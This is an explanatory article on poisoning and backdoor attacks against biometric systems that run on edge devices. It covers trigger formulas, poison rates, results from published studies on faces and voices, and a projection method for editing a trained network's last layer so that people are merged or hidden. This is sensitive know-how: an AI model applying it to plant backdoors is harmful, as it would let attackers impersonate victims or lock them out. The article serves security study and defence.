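# Data poisoning of edge devices that run local biometric processing and inference

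## How a device recognises a person and what an attacker can corrupt

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a machine-learning model, or to build a device's stored record of a user, so that later decisions go wrong in a way the attacker wants. Biometric systems, which recognise people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice, are an obvious target because they control access to phones, payment apps and offices. Many of these systems now run entirely on edge devices, which are hardware close to the user, such as a phone, laptop, door terminal or smart speaker, rather than a server in a data centre. Inference means running a trained model on a new sample.

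An edge device usually gets its models ready-made from a manufacturer and creates its record of the user from data the user provides. Either the models or the record may be corrupt before the first unlock attempt.

### From camera to decision

According to Apple's *Biometric security*, an iPhone's camera looks for a face when the user wakes the phone, and the system normally checks that the person's eyes are open and directed at the screen. The camera then projects thousands of infrared dots to make a depth map and also takes a flat infrared image. To make forgeries harder, it randomises the order of these captures and projects a pattern specific to that device. The signed data go to the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor, where a neural network turns them into numbers. The phone compares these with the numbers it stored when the owner first registered.

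Research systems show the intermediate steps more openly. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, assembled 20 versions of a complete face pipeline from well-known networks. The first network, the detector, takes a 640 by 640 pixel image and outputs a box around each face and the coordinates of five landmarks on it. Alignment, which involves no learning, then rotates and scales the face until the eyes sit 30% and 70% of the way across the crop. A second network runs the liveness check, which tries to tell a living person from a photo, a replayed video or a mask. If the face passes, a third network reduces a 112 by 112 pixel crop to an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The last step is a plain comparison between this embedding and the stored one, with a cut-off.

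Laptops follow much the same order. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, the laptop finds the facial landmarks, checks that the head points within 15 degrees of the device, builds a representation of the face and compares it with those of the enrolled users. At its most basic, this representation is a histogram of light and dark differences around the landmarks rather than the output of a deep network, but the final comparison works the same way.

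Each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it. If an attacker corrupts the detector so that it misplaces the eyes, alignment produces a crooked face, and the later networks receive an input unlike anything they were trained on. Le Roux and colleagues found that a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen) in one network was enough to subvert the whole chain.

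A phone's maker normally trains the embedding network before shipping it, using people other than the phone's owner, until samples of one person land close together and samples of different people land far apart. Apple's *Facial matching security* reports using over a billion images. At enrolment, when the device captures a person's first samples, it runs the trained network on them and stores the resulting embedding, or set of embeddings, as the template. An attacker can therefore target either the network, which determines where everyone's samples land, or the template, which records where one person's samples should land. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, draws the same distinction between poisoning the network and poisoning the user's template.

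### Similarity, thresholds and error rates

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their length:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| · |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

For simplicity, this example uses vectors of three numbers instead of 512. The owner's template is t = (2, 1, 2), a new sample from the owner is a = (2, 2, 1), and a sample from a stranger is b = (1, −2, 2). All three have length 3. The owner scores (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89 against the template, and the stranger scores (2 − 2 + 4)/9 = 0.44. A device with a threshold of 0.6 correctly accepts the owner and rejects the stranger. A threshold of 0.4 would let the stranger in, which is a false accept, and a threshold of 0.9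 would turn the owner away, which is a false reject.

Error rates can only be calculated over more than one attempt. Suppose the owner tries five times and scores 0.95, 0.89, 0.83, 0.76 and 0.58 (the last in bad light), while five strangers score 0.64, 0.44, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.12.

| Threshold | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
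| 0.6 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.7 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.9 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

At 0.6 the two rates coincide, so the equal error rate of this toy system is 20%. Researchers like that figure because it sums up a system in one number without requiring them to choose a threshold. Product makers set the threshold higher, because a false reject only makes the owner look at the device again, while a false accept may let someone empty the owner's bank account. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sets limits of 1 in 50,000 for false accepts and 10% for false rejects. For its face login with a single enrolled user, Microsoft gives a false accept rate of less than 1 in 100,000 and a false reject rate of less than 5%.

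Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives the chance that a random person can unlock a device as below 1 in 1 million for Face ID and below 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, the fingerprint system. The chance rises to as much as 1 in 500,000 with two enrolled appearances and 1 in 10,000 with five enrolled fingers. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of enrolled records because a stranger could match any one of them. Microsoft compensates by raising the matching threshold when several people enrol on one machine.

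All these figures concern random strangers. Google (2018) pointed out that neither rate accounts for an active attacker, which is why Android also measures a spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts in which a photo, mask, moulded finger or recording gets through. But even that test assumes that nobody has tampered with the device beforehand. The testers delete all existing profiles, enrol a new one and present their fakes. A face model that misbehaves only when someone wears a particular pair of glasses would still score well, because none of the testers would be wearing them.

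### Fingerprints and voices

A fingerprint sensor has less searching to do because the finger is already resting on it. Apple's Touch ID reads the finger at any angle and maps the direction in which the ridges flow. It discards the fine detail needed to reconstruct the print and stores the resulting map of nodes as the template. Each touch covers a slightly different patch of skin, and the system adds newly found overlapping nodes to the map as the owner uses the phone. After a year of use, the template therefore depends partly on whatever has touched the sensor and been accepted as a match.

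Voice systems work more like face systems. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division into training, enrolment and recognition, with speaker embeddings that are often compared by cosine similarity. The signal differs, however, because background noise and the choice of microphone alter it, and a speaker is easy to record. Researchers were already getting past speaker verification with replayed recordings in the 1990s. People can also imitate a voice by ear, so Android measures a separate imposter acceptance rate for mimicry, which it does not do for fingerprints.

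Kamel and colleagues also cover a newer design that connects an audio encoder to a language model, which then generates a written answer on whether the speaker is the right person. This design doesn't quite fit the description of recognition as comparing points against a threshold, and an attacker might hide spoken instructions in the audio. Kamel and colleagues consider poisoning underexplored in audio, with no standard benchmarks or threat models, so there is less evidence about corrupted voice systems than about corrupted face systems.

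### Poisoning, tampering and presentation attacks

NIST, the US standards institute, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning in the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or altering samples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces. In evasion, the attacker alters the input when the model is used, without changing the model.

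A presentation attack is the biometric counterpart of evasion. The framework standard from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device while it collects the sample, such as holding up a photo, wearing a mask or playing a recording. Vassilev and colleagues cite the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures in the second half of 2020. A presentation attack doesn't change the models or the template, so the attacker has to repeat it each time they want to get in.

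The main advantage of poisoning for an attacker is repeated access without a disguise. In the scenario of Lovisotto and colleagues, the attacker does some awkward work at the start, and from then on can unlock the victim's phone with an unaltered face. The researchers also note a limit on the threat. An attacker who can already feed arbitrary images into the system has no reason to poison it, because a picture of the owner would be enough.

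Stealing a model, which the NIST taxonomy calls model extraction and classifies as a privacy attack, doesn't change anything on the device either. It matters here because an attacker who knows the network's weights can craft stronger attacks against it.

Tampering means changing the weights or the stored records directly, without using a learning algorithm. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies direct changes to a trained model as model poisoning, but leaves attacks on the underlying platform, such as breaking into an operating system, to conventional cybersecurity. Overwriting somebody's template in storage would presumably also fall under conventional cybersecurity.

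The difference between tampering and poisoning hardly matters to the phone's owner. In the three-vector example, suppose the owner's template gains a second entry equal to b, and the phone accepts a match with either entry. The stranger now scores a perfect 1, and the owner still scores 0.89. An intruder with control of the storage may have written that entry, which is tampering, or the phone's own update routine may have added it after a series of doctored samples, which is poisoning. The stored numbers and every later unlock are identical in both cases. An account of poisoning that left out tampering would omit the more direct way to get the same result.

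The effect of a false entry also depends on how the phone stores its entries. If the phone keeps a single average of the two entries instead, the stranger scores 0.85 and the owner drops to 0.52, below a threshold of 0.6. The false entry then admits the stranger, as before, but also locks the owner out.

### What an attacker can reach, and who can reach it

Attackers want one of three things from a biometric device. Impersonation gets the wrong person accepted, which is an integrity violation in NIST's terms. Lock-out gets the right person refused, which is an availability breakdown. Hiding stops the system from detecting or recognising someone it should pick out, which is of little use against a phone but valuable against a door camera with a watch list. The points of attack below follow the order in which a device acquires what is at risk.

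1. Training data. A data supplier can add or alter samples, and where a developer gathers public material, an outsider can too: Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for large models. Private collections are harder to get at. Apple's material included infrared and depth images from studies with consenting participants, which an outsider would struggle to reach, though people inside such a project might not. The research on faces has concentrated on impersonation. Hiding is possible in principle, since backdoors in general object detectors can make objects disappear.

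2. The delivered model. Whoever trains a network for somebody else controls everything about it, including the data and the training objective. A face system may contain three networks from three suppliers, and any of them could be the bad one. Someone who alters the file on its way to the device gets a similar result without having trained anything. The aims are the same as with training data, and Vassilev and colleagues call resistance to this kind of supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

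3. The enrolled template. The administrator of a door terminal can register one person under another's name, or delete a record and so lock its owner out. On a phone, a partner who knows the passcode may be able to add a finger, because the passcode is what Apple demands before anyone creates or removes a fingerprint. How far an intruder in the operating system can get depends on the hardware. Android calls a biometric pipeline secure only if such an intruder can neither read raw biometric data nor inject synthetic data to sway the decision, and it lets its lowest class of biometric unlock do without that protection. Insiders matter here as well. In the main scenario of Le Roux and colleagues, an employee enrols while wearing a chosen pattern, and any accomplice who wears the same pattern can later pass as that employee.

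4. The updated template. Many devices refresh the template as the owner's appearance changes, which opens it to a person who merely holds the device for a while and presents samples to its sensor. The attacker of Lovisotto and colleagues has no digital access whatever. The aim is impersonation, and it has to be gentle: an owner whose face stops working will probably enrol again and wipe out the attacker's progress. Lock-out through this route is easier to cause and shorter-lived.

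5. The shared federated model. In federated learning, many devices compute updates to one common model while their raw data stay where they are. The attackers here are other participants, who need no access to the victim's device because they send their own false updates to the server that combines them. They can aim at chosen errors, impersonation included, or at making the model worse for everybody, though Vassilev and colleagues report that the latter usually takes control of a large percentage of the participants. The opening exists only where a maker actually trains this way.

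Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. They document three cases, none of them biometric: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. All three kept learning after release from whatever strangers sent them. A face network that the maker trains once and freezes doesn't have that weakness, but a template that updates itself after every successful unlock has a smaller version of it.

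### What local processing changes

Apple and Microsoft both keep the template on the user's device. An attacker who breaks into one phone and rewrites its records gains access only to that phone, whereas rewriting the records in a central database would affect everyone in it. A draft of NIST's guidance on digital identity recommended local comparison because central systems invite larger attacks. Bringer objected in a public comment that this was not fully correct, because some local implementations are much easier to attack. An attack that works on one weak device may also work on many others, for instance if a flaw lets attackers run their own code remotely.

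Bringer's argument was about software flaws, but it seems at least as strong for models. A million phones may all use the same face network file, even though their templates differ. A supplier who corrupts that file doesn't need to break into any phone, because normal manufacturing and updates deliver it to all of them. Local processing therefore limits the damage from a false template to one user, but a false model can still affect every phone that uses it.

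Local processing also makes poisoning harder to detect. An operator who runs recognition on a server can keep the scores and might notice one face matching forty accounts. Apple discards each face image once the device has computed its representation, and the data never reach the company. This protects privacy, but it leaves Apple with no central record in which a pattern of wrong matches could show up. The owner is badly placed to notice a false accept, because it happens while someone else has the phone. The owner does see false rejects, but a device that only just meets Android's limit rejects one honest attempt in ten anyway, so a slightly higher failure rate from a poisoned model would be hard to tell from the effect of poor lighting.

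## Backdoors from poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to corrupt a face model used on a million phones by supplying some of its training pictures, without breaking into the company that trains it. In 2017 *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, described how an outside supplier can plant a backdoor in a neural network. That year Chen, Liu and colleagues planted backdoors with poisoned data alone, using a pair of glasses as one of the triggers.

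### How a network picks up a second rule

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs agree with the labels on the training samples, using any pattern in the data that helps. Suppose a dataset contains a few thousand pictures of different people with a blue square in the corner, all labelled "Alice". The square predicts the label perfectly, so training strengthens the weights that respond to it. The network also learns the ordinary differences between faces from the other pictures, which are labelled correctly. The trained network therefore recognizes faces normally but identifies people as Alice when the square is present. Tests on clean pictures don't reveal this because none of them contain the square.

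Le Roux and colleagues write the alteration of a single image as

x′ = (1 − M) ⊗ x + α · M ⊗ T + (1 − α) · M ⊗ x

where x is the clean image, T is the trigger and ⊗ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask M is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls transparency: at 1 the trigger hides whatever is beneath it, and at lower values the face shows through. Take a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 and a white trigger of brightness 1. Outside the mask the pixel stays at 0.2. Inside the mask it becomes 1 if α = 1, but only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 if α = 0.3.

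A patch trigger, such as a small square or a pair of glasses, covers part of the face and is usually opaque, while a diffuse trigger covers the whole face and is usually faint. The diffuse trigger in these experiments is a sine wave, which puts soft light and dark bands across the face.

The poison rate, β, is the fraction of the data that the attacker alters. At β = 0.05, a dataset of a million images contains 50,000 poisoned ones.

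The attacker also has to decide whether to change the labels. They can add the trigger to pictures of many different people and relabel them all as one target person. The trigger is the only thing these pictures have in common, so the network has to use it to predict the label, but anyone who looks through the target's folder will see pictures of other people. Alternatively, the attacker can add the trigger only to pictures of the target and leave the labels correct. These pictures pass a check of the labels, but the network can already recognise the target by face, so it depends less on the trigger.

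With changed labels, every trigger that Le Roux and colleagues tried on MobileFaceNet, a small embedding network designed for phones, reached a 100% attack success rate on all seven test sets. With correct labels, the small patch succeeded 0.1% to 3.5% of the time and the sine wave 25% to 62%, and only a large mask pattern reached 100%. The poison rate was 5% for changed labels and 30% for correct ones. The 30% is presumably a share of the target's own pictures, since one person's pictures are unlikely to make up 30% of a dataset with thousands of people.

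Poisoning that keeps labels correct suits an attacker with very little access. *WICKED ODDITIES*, a conference paper, considers an attacker who provides data only for the target class and knows nothing about the other classes or the model. In face recognition, for example, a participant might contribute pictures of just one person. Choosing which few of those pictures to poison, instead of picking them at random, raised the attack success rate.

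An attacker who changes the labels needs few poisoned samples. Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poison rate for MobileFaceNet from 5% to 0.05%, and the small patch still worked at least 99.5% of the time. At 0.01%, it worked only 0.4% to 4.2% of the time. The likely reason is how often poisoned images appeared in the training batches of 1,024 images, which was roughly every second batch at 0.05% and every tenth at 0.01%. At the lower rate, the network seems to forget the trigger before the next poisoned batch. The cut-off therefore depends on the batch size and might differ under another training schedule.

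### Recognising people who were not in the training set

An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. If the list includes Alice, a backdoor can make the network output "Alice" whenever the trigger appears. A phone's face network performs open-set recognition, which means it has no such list and the owner isn't in its training data. The attacker therefore can't label any training pictures with the owner's name.

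During training, however, the network does have a list. Developers attach a temporary final layer that holds one direction in embedding space for each person in the dataset. ArcFace, one of three training losses in the experiments of Le Roux and colleagues, penalises the network by

L = −log [ exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θ_j) ) ]

Here θ_y is the angle between the sample's embedding and the direction of the person named on its label, and the sum is over everyone else. The margin m makes the correct angle count as larger than it is, so the network must place samples of the same person very close together to get a low loss. The scale s controls how sharply the loss changes with the angles.

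If thousands of triggered pictures of different people all carry the label t, the network can lower its loss on them only by mapping every triggered face towards the direction of t, whoever is in the picture. After training, the developer discards the final layer and its list of names, but the weights that map triggered faces to that part of the embedding space remain.

The backdoor is useful only if the device has a template stored in or near that reserved region. Most of these attacks therefore need an insider who enrols while wearing the trigger. The device then stores a template inside the region, and an accomplice wearing the same trigger produces an embedding there too. If all triggered faces fall within 20 degrees of one direction, any two of them are at most 40 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.766, well above a threshold of 0.6.

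Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, reported that attacks designed for fixed lists of people worked in simple classification but performed poorly in open-set face recognition. They used a special training loss to implant the backdoor, so the attacker must control the training as well as the data. Le Roux and colleagues then showed that data poisoning alone is enough. They started with networks that already recognised faces well and trained them further on the poisoned data, which may have helped. Their result considerably broadens the threat, because far more people can contribute pictures to a dataset than can change a developer's training code.

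A "master face" backdoor is meant to remove the need for an insider by making a triggered face match many people who enrolled normally. Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways of training one. In the first, they put the trigger on random pictures and shuffled the labels among identities. In the second, they added a loss term that pulled triggered and clean embeddings together, which only a malicious trainer could do. Neither exceeded a 15.2% attack success rate, and the highest rates came from the networks that had trained least well.

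Geometry limits how many people one triggered face can match. Unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular. If one embedding has a cosine similarity of at least c with k mutually perpendicular embeddings, then k · c² can't exceed 1, so k is at most 2 at a threshold of 0.6 and at most 11 at 0.3. Real faces aren't spread out so perfectly, but the training loss works against the attacker by pushing different people's embeddings apart. Shuffling the labels instead made triggered faces match each other, between 95.5% and 100% of the time when the embedding networks were tested alone. Because their embeddings couldn't be close to everyone's, they had clustered in a separate region, which an insider could again exploit.

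### One poisoned network in a complete face system

An attack's success rate against an isolated network is weak evidence of how well it will work on a device that runs three networks in sequence. The detector may miss a face with a strange pattern on it, alignment may distort the pattern, and the liveness check may reject it. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 pipelines from two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks. They ran 15 attack scenarios, with a backdoor in at most one network at a time. One scenario used no backdoor and relied on an adversarial mask at enrolment.

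They first tested each poisoned network alone.

To poison the face detectors, the researchers overlaid the trigger on faces in the training pictures and rotated the landmark labels for those faces by 30 degrees. The best of these detectors misplaced the landmarks on 99.6% of faces with the trigger, while still finding clean faces about as well as before. Another version of the attack taught the detector to report a face wherever the trigger appeared, with a success rate of up to 99.3%.

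For the liveness checks, the researchers added the trigger to 10% of the training data, all of it pictures of photos and screens, and changed the labels from "spoof" to "live". The poisoned checks passed between 99.9% and 100% of spoofs with the trigger. Poisoning changed their ordinary performance only slightly. Depending on the trigger, one network's equal error rate went from 2.8% when clean to between 2.0% and 3.4% when poisoned, and the other's went from 4.5% to between 3.4% and 5.5%. A manufacturer who compared these figures would have no reason to reject the poisoned versions, so tests for hidden behaviour have to measure more than accuracy.

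To measure what happens in the full system, Le Roux and colleagues define a survival rate:

survival rate = detection rate × liveness pass rate × false match rate

The detection rate is the detector's average precision on triggered faces, a standard score treated here as the share of those faces found. The liveness pass rate covers only detected faces, and the false match rate covers only pairs of different people whose faces both reached the matching step. Both people in each pair carry the trigger, as the insider and the accomplice would.

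In the main results table's most successful attack on the pipeline, the detector has learnt to shift landmarks when the sine wave is present. It finds 97.4% of the triggered faces. The untouched liveness check passes 97.6% of those, and the untouched embedding network wrongly matches 98.3% of the remaining pairs. The survival rate is 0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 0.934, or 93.4%, which is the figure the paper emphasises. The same attack reached 93.9% with a different embedding network, RobFaceNet.

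The following results are all for that same pipeline.

| Poisoned network | Trigger | Detected | Passed liveness | Falsely matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Sine wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Opaque patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, invented faces | Sine wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
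| Liveness check | Sine wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Embedding network, changed labels | Sine wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Embedding network, changed labels | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Embedding network, correct labels | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

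The backdoor is most effective in the detector, even though the detector has no part in deciding who somebody is. Wrong landmarks produce crooked faces unlike those the embedding network was trained on, and the network maps nearly all of them to the same place in the embedding space.

However, this depends heavily on the liveness check. The 93.4% figure is for a network called AENet, which passed almost all the crooked faces. When Le Roux and colleagues replaced AENet with MobileNetV2, the same attack survived between 0.7% and 1.6% of the time, because MobileNetV2 rejected nearly everything that the detector had distorted. Choosing a different unpoisoned component elsewhere in the system can therefore stop the attack almost completely. A manufacturer can't count on this, since MobileNetV2 let through about as much as AENet, and sometimes more, in attacks with the sine wave and invented faces.

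Part of the sine wave's effect has nothing to do with poisoning. In the row for a poisoned liveness check, the embedding network, MobileFaceNet, is clean but still matches 89.6% of pairs of different people. The bands across the face are evidently enough to cause these false matches. Multiplying this figure by the detection and liveness rates of the other clean networks gives about 67%, against 71.3% when the embedding network is poisoned. The comparison is rough, since the 89.6% comes from spoofs and the other figures from live faces, but it suggests that poisoning MobileFaceNet added little to the pattern's existing effect. A stronger embedding network, IRSE50, matched only 21% of such pairs when clean and 48% when poisoned.

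With the small patch, by contrast, poisoning causes nearly all the matches. A clean MobileFaceNet matched 2.9% of pairs, and one poisoned with changed labels matched 97.8%. The patch fails instead because AENet lets only about a fifth of the patched faces through.

The survival rate also leaves out what may be the most useful attack on a phone. It is based on pairs of different people with the same trigger. That fits an office door with an insider among the staff, but not a personal phone, because the owner does the enrolling and has no reason to wear the trigger. If the phone's liveness check is poisoned, a thief could do without an insider by holding up a printed photo of the owner with the trigger on it. The check would classify the photo as live, and the embedding network would compare the owner's face with the owner's template. Le Roux and colleagues describe this use of a triggered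 photo or video, but their full-system figures don't measure how often it would match.

### Spoof features hidden in live faces

The poisoned liveness data described so far includes photos of screens labeled "live", which a careful reviewer would notice. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes a way to keep both the pictures and the labels plausible.

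The attacker first chooses a spoof, such as a face on a phone screen, to serve as the trigger instead of a visible addition such as a square or a pair of glasses. An encoder-decoder network from earlier work on hiding people's identities in photos then embeds features of that spoof in pictures of live people. Each output should look like the live picture, but its features, as extracted by a face recognition network, should be closer to the spoof's. The attacker swaps some of the live training pictures for these altered versions. They still show live people, so the label "live" is correct, but the liveness check learns to associate the spoof's features with that label and later accepts the spoof itself.

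Iwamatsu and colleagues tested this on two liveness checks and two public datasets. It worked perfectly in two of the combinations they report, though only with a great deal of poisoned data:

- A method called STDN, which had trained on printed photos and then faced screens, accepted the chosen spoof 100% of the time at a poison rate of 50%. Its average error on other samples rose from 12.68% to 19.06%.
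- A method called PatchNet accepted it 100% of the time at a poison rate of 60%, and its average error fell slightly, from 2.56% to 1.98%.

On the second dataset, the best result for the hidden features was 43.33%, at a poison rate of 80%. STDN also resisted the attack in an easier test, where recognition conditions were closer to training conditions. The researchers describe the attack as hard to detect because overall accuracy barely changes. That is true for PatchNet, but a developer might well investigate a rise from 12.68% to 19.06%.

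The amount of data the attacker must replace is the greater obstacle. Someone who can replace half of the live pictures in a dataset probably supplies the dataset or trains the model. Either of them could plant a backdoor by simpler means, and anyone who holds the finished network could edit its weights. The attack matters more as evidence that even careful inspection of the pictures can miss poisoned data.

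### Clicks and delays in speech

Speaker recognition has the same split between fixed lists and unknown people, and the split affects the results even more. In speaker identification, the network picks one voice from a list it trained on. In speaker verification, as on a phone or smart speaker, it decides whether a new sample matches a person who enrolled after training.

In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicks like those of a pen, keyboard or mouse as triggers. Each click lasted 220 milliseconds and could occur anywhere in a recording. To attack one target among 5,994 speakers, they added a click to a fifth of the recordings of 250 other people and relabeled those recordings as the target. This affected only 0.85% of the training data. The model then identified recordings with the click as the target 97.49% of the time,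 and its accuracy on clean recordings went from 92.17% to 92.14%.

They also planted up to 50 backdoors in one network, each with its own click and target. The average success rate fell to about 66%, but a click almost never triggered another click's target. When they used a single click for 20 targets, the click triggered the intended target only 5% of the time and some other target 95% of the time.

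Verification was far harder to attack. The victim, whom the attacker wants to impersonate, isn't in the training data, so the poisoned labels have to name somebody else. Fortier and colleagues chose a training speaker whose voice resembled the victim's, hoping that a region reserved near that speaker would also cover the victim. When they reused the targets from their earlier experiment and chose the victims most similar to them, success rates were mostly below 20%. They then picked the 20 most similar pairs from all 1,211 enrolled speakers and all the training speakers. Several pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.80 gave success rates above 90%, but others that were just as similar failed.

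Such pairs are rare. Most enrolled speakers had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70 with their nearest neighbour in the training set. The attacker would also need to know who the victim is before training. The experiment used a lenient threshold, set near the equal error rate, which was 2.38% for the clean system. At that rate, the system would accept roughly one random stranger in 42, whereas Android's limit for its biometric locks is one in 50,000. A stricter threshold would presumably reduce the number of possible victims further. Fortier and colleagues did not try the insider approach from the face experiments, in which the enrolled person also makes the click, so its effect on voice verification is still unknown.

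A click is at least audible. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, used a trigger that changes only the timing of the sound. They passed speech through an all-pass filter, which keeps every frequency at its original strength but delays some frequencies more than others. In terms of phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, the filter does the following at every frequency f:

phase out(f) = phase in(f) + phase shift(f)

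The shift is the same for every recording, but the results differ because the original speech does. The network therefore has to learn the shift rather than a fixed sound. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack succeeded in 97.00% of attempts on average across two datasets and three types of network, and in at least 94% in every case. Measures of speech quality hardly changed, and a speech-to-text system transcribed the altered recordings nearly as well as the originals.

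Further tests confirmed that the timing was responsible. Keeping only the change in phase preserved a 99.8% success rate, while keeping only the strength of each frequency reduced it to 0.3%. The filter used in training was centred on 4,000 hertz, and moving it by 500 hertz in either direction cut the success rate from 98.7% to 1.5% or less. This specificity makes accidental activation unlikely and makes the trigger hard for a tester to find by trial and error.

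These results are all for identifying a speaker from a list of 251. A smart speaker that tells household members apart learns their voices after the manufacturer has finished training, so the results for verification are a better guide to how it would behave. Those results are much less favourable to the attacker.

### Digital and physical triggers

Most of these experiments added the trigger to a stored file. The survival rates in the table come from images that a computer altered before the detector ran. Fortier and colleagues mixed their clicks into the recordings digitally, and Iwamatsu and colleagues used stored images of spoofs without presenting one to a live camera. Someone at a locked device can't edit the image between the camera and the processor, so they have to wear, hold or play something, and the trigger has to work despite changes from the lighting, the angle and the sensor.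 Voth and colleagues trained with both physical and digital triggers, but most of what is known about real conditions comes from a few small tests.

Le Roux and colleagues printed their detector triggers on white paper and held them up to a webcam. The pattern that makes a detector report a nonexistent face worked reliably. When the insider and the attacker used the same pattern, the survival rate was above 95%. This is not very surprising, because both show the system the same piece of paper, which it has in effect enrolled. The landmark attack, which had done best in digital tests, was unstable. The landmarks flickered between their correct and shifted positions, and the researchers didn't compute a survival rate for this attack.

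They also poisoned a copy of MobileFaceNet so that a beige sticky note would trigger the backdoor. The training images used 20 photos of the note at various angles, to prepare the network for some variation. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when tested digitally. They then photographed ten people holding a real note, in nine sessions over two days, and ran the pictures through a complete pipeline. About 70% of the attacks still worked when both pictures were from the same day, but only about 20% did when the pictures were from different days, probably because the light had changed. Covering two edges of the note with a hand, drawing on it or squeezing it could also make the attack fail.

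An insider normally enrols on one day and the accomplice turns up on another, so 20% is the more relevant figure. If a terminal allowed five attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the accomplice would get in about two times out of three. In practice, attempts in the same light would probably succeed or fail together, and the test was too small for a precise estimate.

Audio triggers worked better in a physical test. Xiong and colleagues altered recordings with an all-pass filter, played 200 per network through a phone's loudspeaker, and recorded them with a computer one metre away in an ordinary room. The attack succeeded 96.5%, 99% and 78% of the time against the three networks. However, a person can't apply an all-pass filter to their voice while speaking, so the attacker has to play a recording. A liveness check for voice should catch this, but the experiment didn't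 include one.

Whether a trigger works also depends on the sensor. The physical face tests used an ordinary colour webcam, a reasonable proxy for the camera in a cheap door terminal or tablet. An iPhone uses infrared and depth images instead, and a trigger that relies on its beige colour might not show up in them. An attacker could design a trigger for infrared and poison the training data with it, but would first need access to a private dataset. None of these experiments tested a system that uses infrared or depth images.

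## Changes to a model between training and use

An attacker without access to the training data may still be able to change the network after training. Developers usually test a network at full precision on a server, then compress it, package it in an app or system update, and ship it to devices, which load it into working memory when needed. If someone changes the weights during one of these later steps, the earlier tests won't reveal it because they were run on the original network.

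### Editing the last layer

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) planted backdoors in a trained face recognition network with a single matrix multiplication, without retraining it. The altered network makes errors on ordinary photos of people the attacker chose in advance, so nobody has to wear a trigger.

The last layer of an embedding network is usually a plain matrix, W. It multiplies the output h of the layer before it to give the embedding, e = Wh. The attacker chooses a direction x in the embedding space and removes it with a projection P, which subtracts from each embedding the part that points along x:

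Pe = e − [(e · x) / (x · x)] x

A projection is a matrix, so the attacker can replace W with the product PW. PW has the same shape as W, and the network needs no extra layer.

To merge two people, the attacker removes each embedding's component along the difference between the two people's average embeddings. Suppose one person's average embedding is (1, 0, 0) and the other's is (0, 1, 0). The difference is x = (1, −1, 0), and x · x = 2. The first person's embedding has a dot product of 1 with x, so it becomes (1, 0, 0) − ½(1, −1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The second person's has a dot product of −1 with x, so it becomes (0, 1, 0) + ½(1, −1, 0), which is also (0.5, 0.5, 0). A third person's embedding at (0, 0, 1) has a dot product of 0 with x and does not change.

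To hide one person, the attacker projects out the average direction of that person's embeddings. For example, two photos of the same person might have embeddings (0.98, 0.2, 0) and (0.98, 0, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is 0.96 because they share a large first entry. Removing the shared direction x = (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2), which are perpendicular, so the similarity drops to 0.

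Other people's embeddings lose very little, because a random embedding in 512 dimensions has on average 1/512, or about 0.2%, of its squared length along any one direction. In the three-dimensional example, the average share would be a third.

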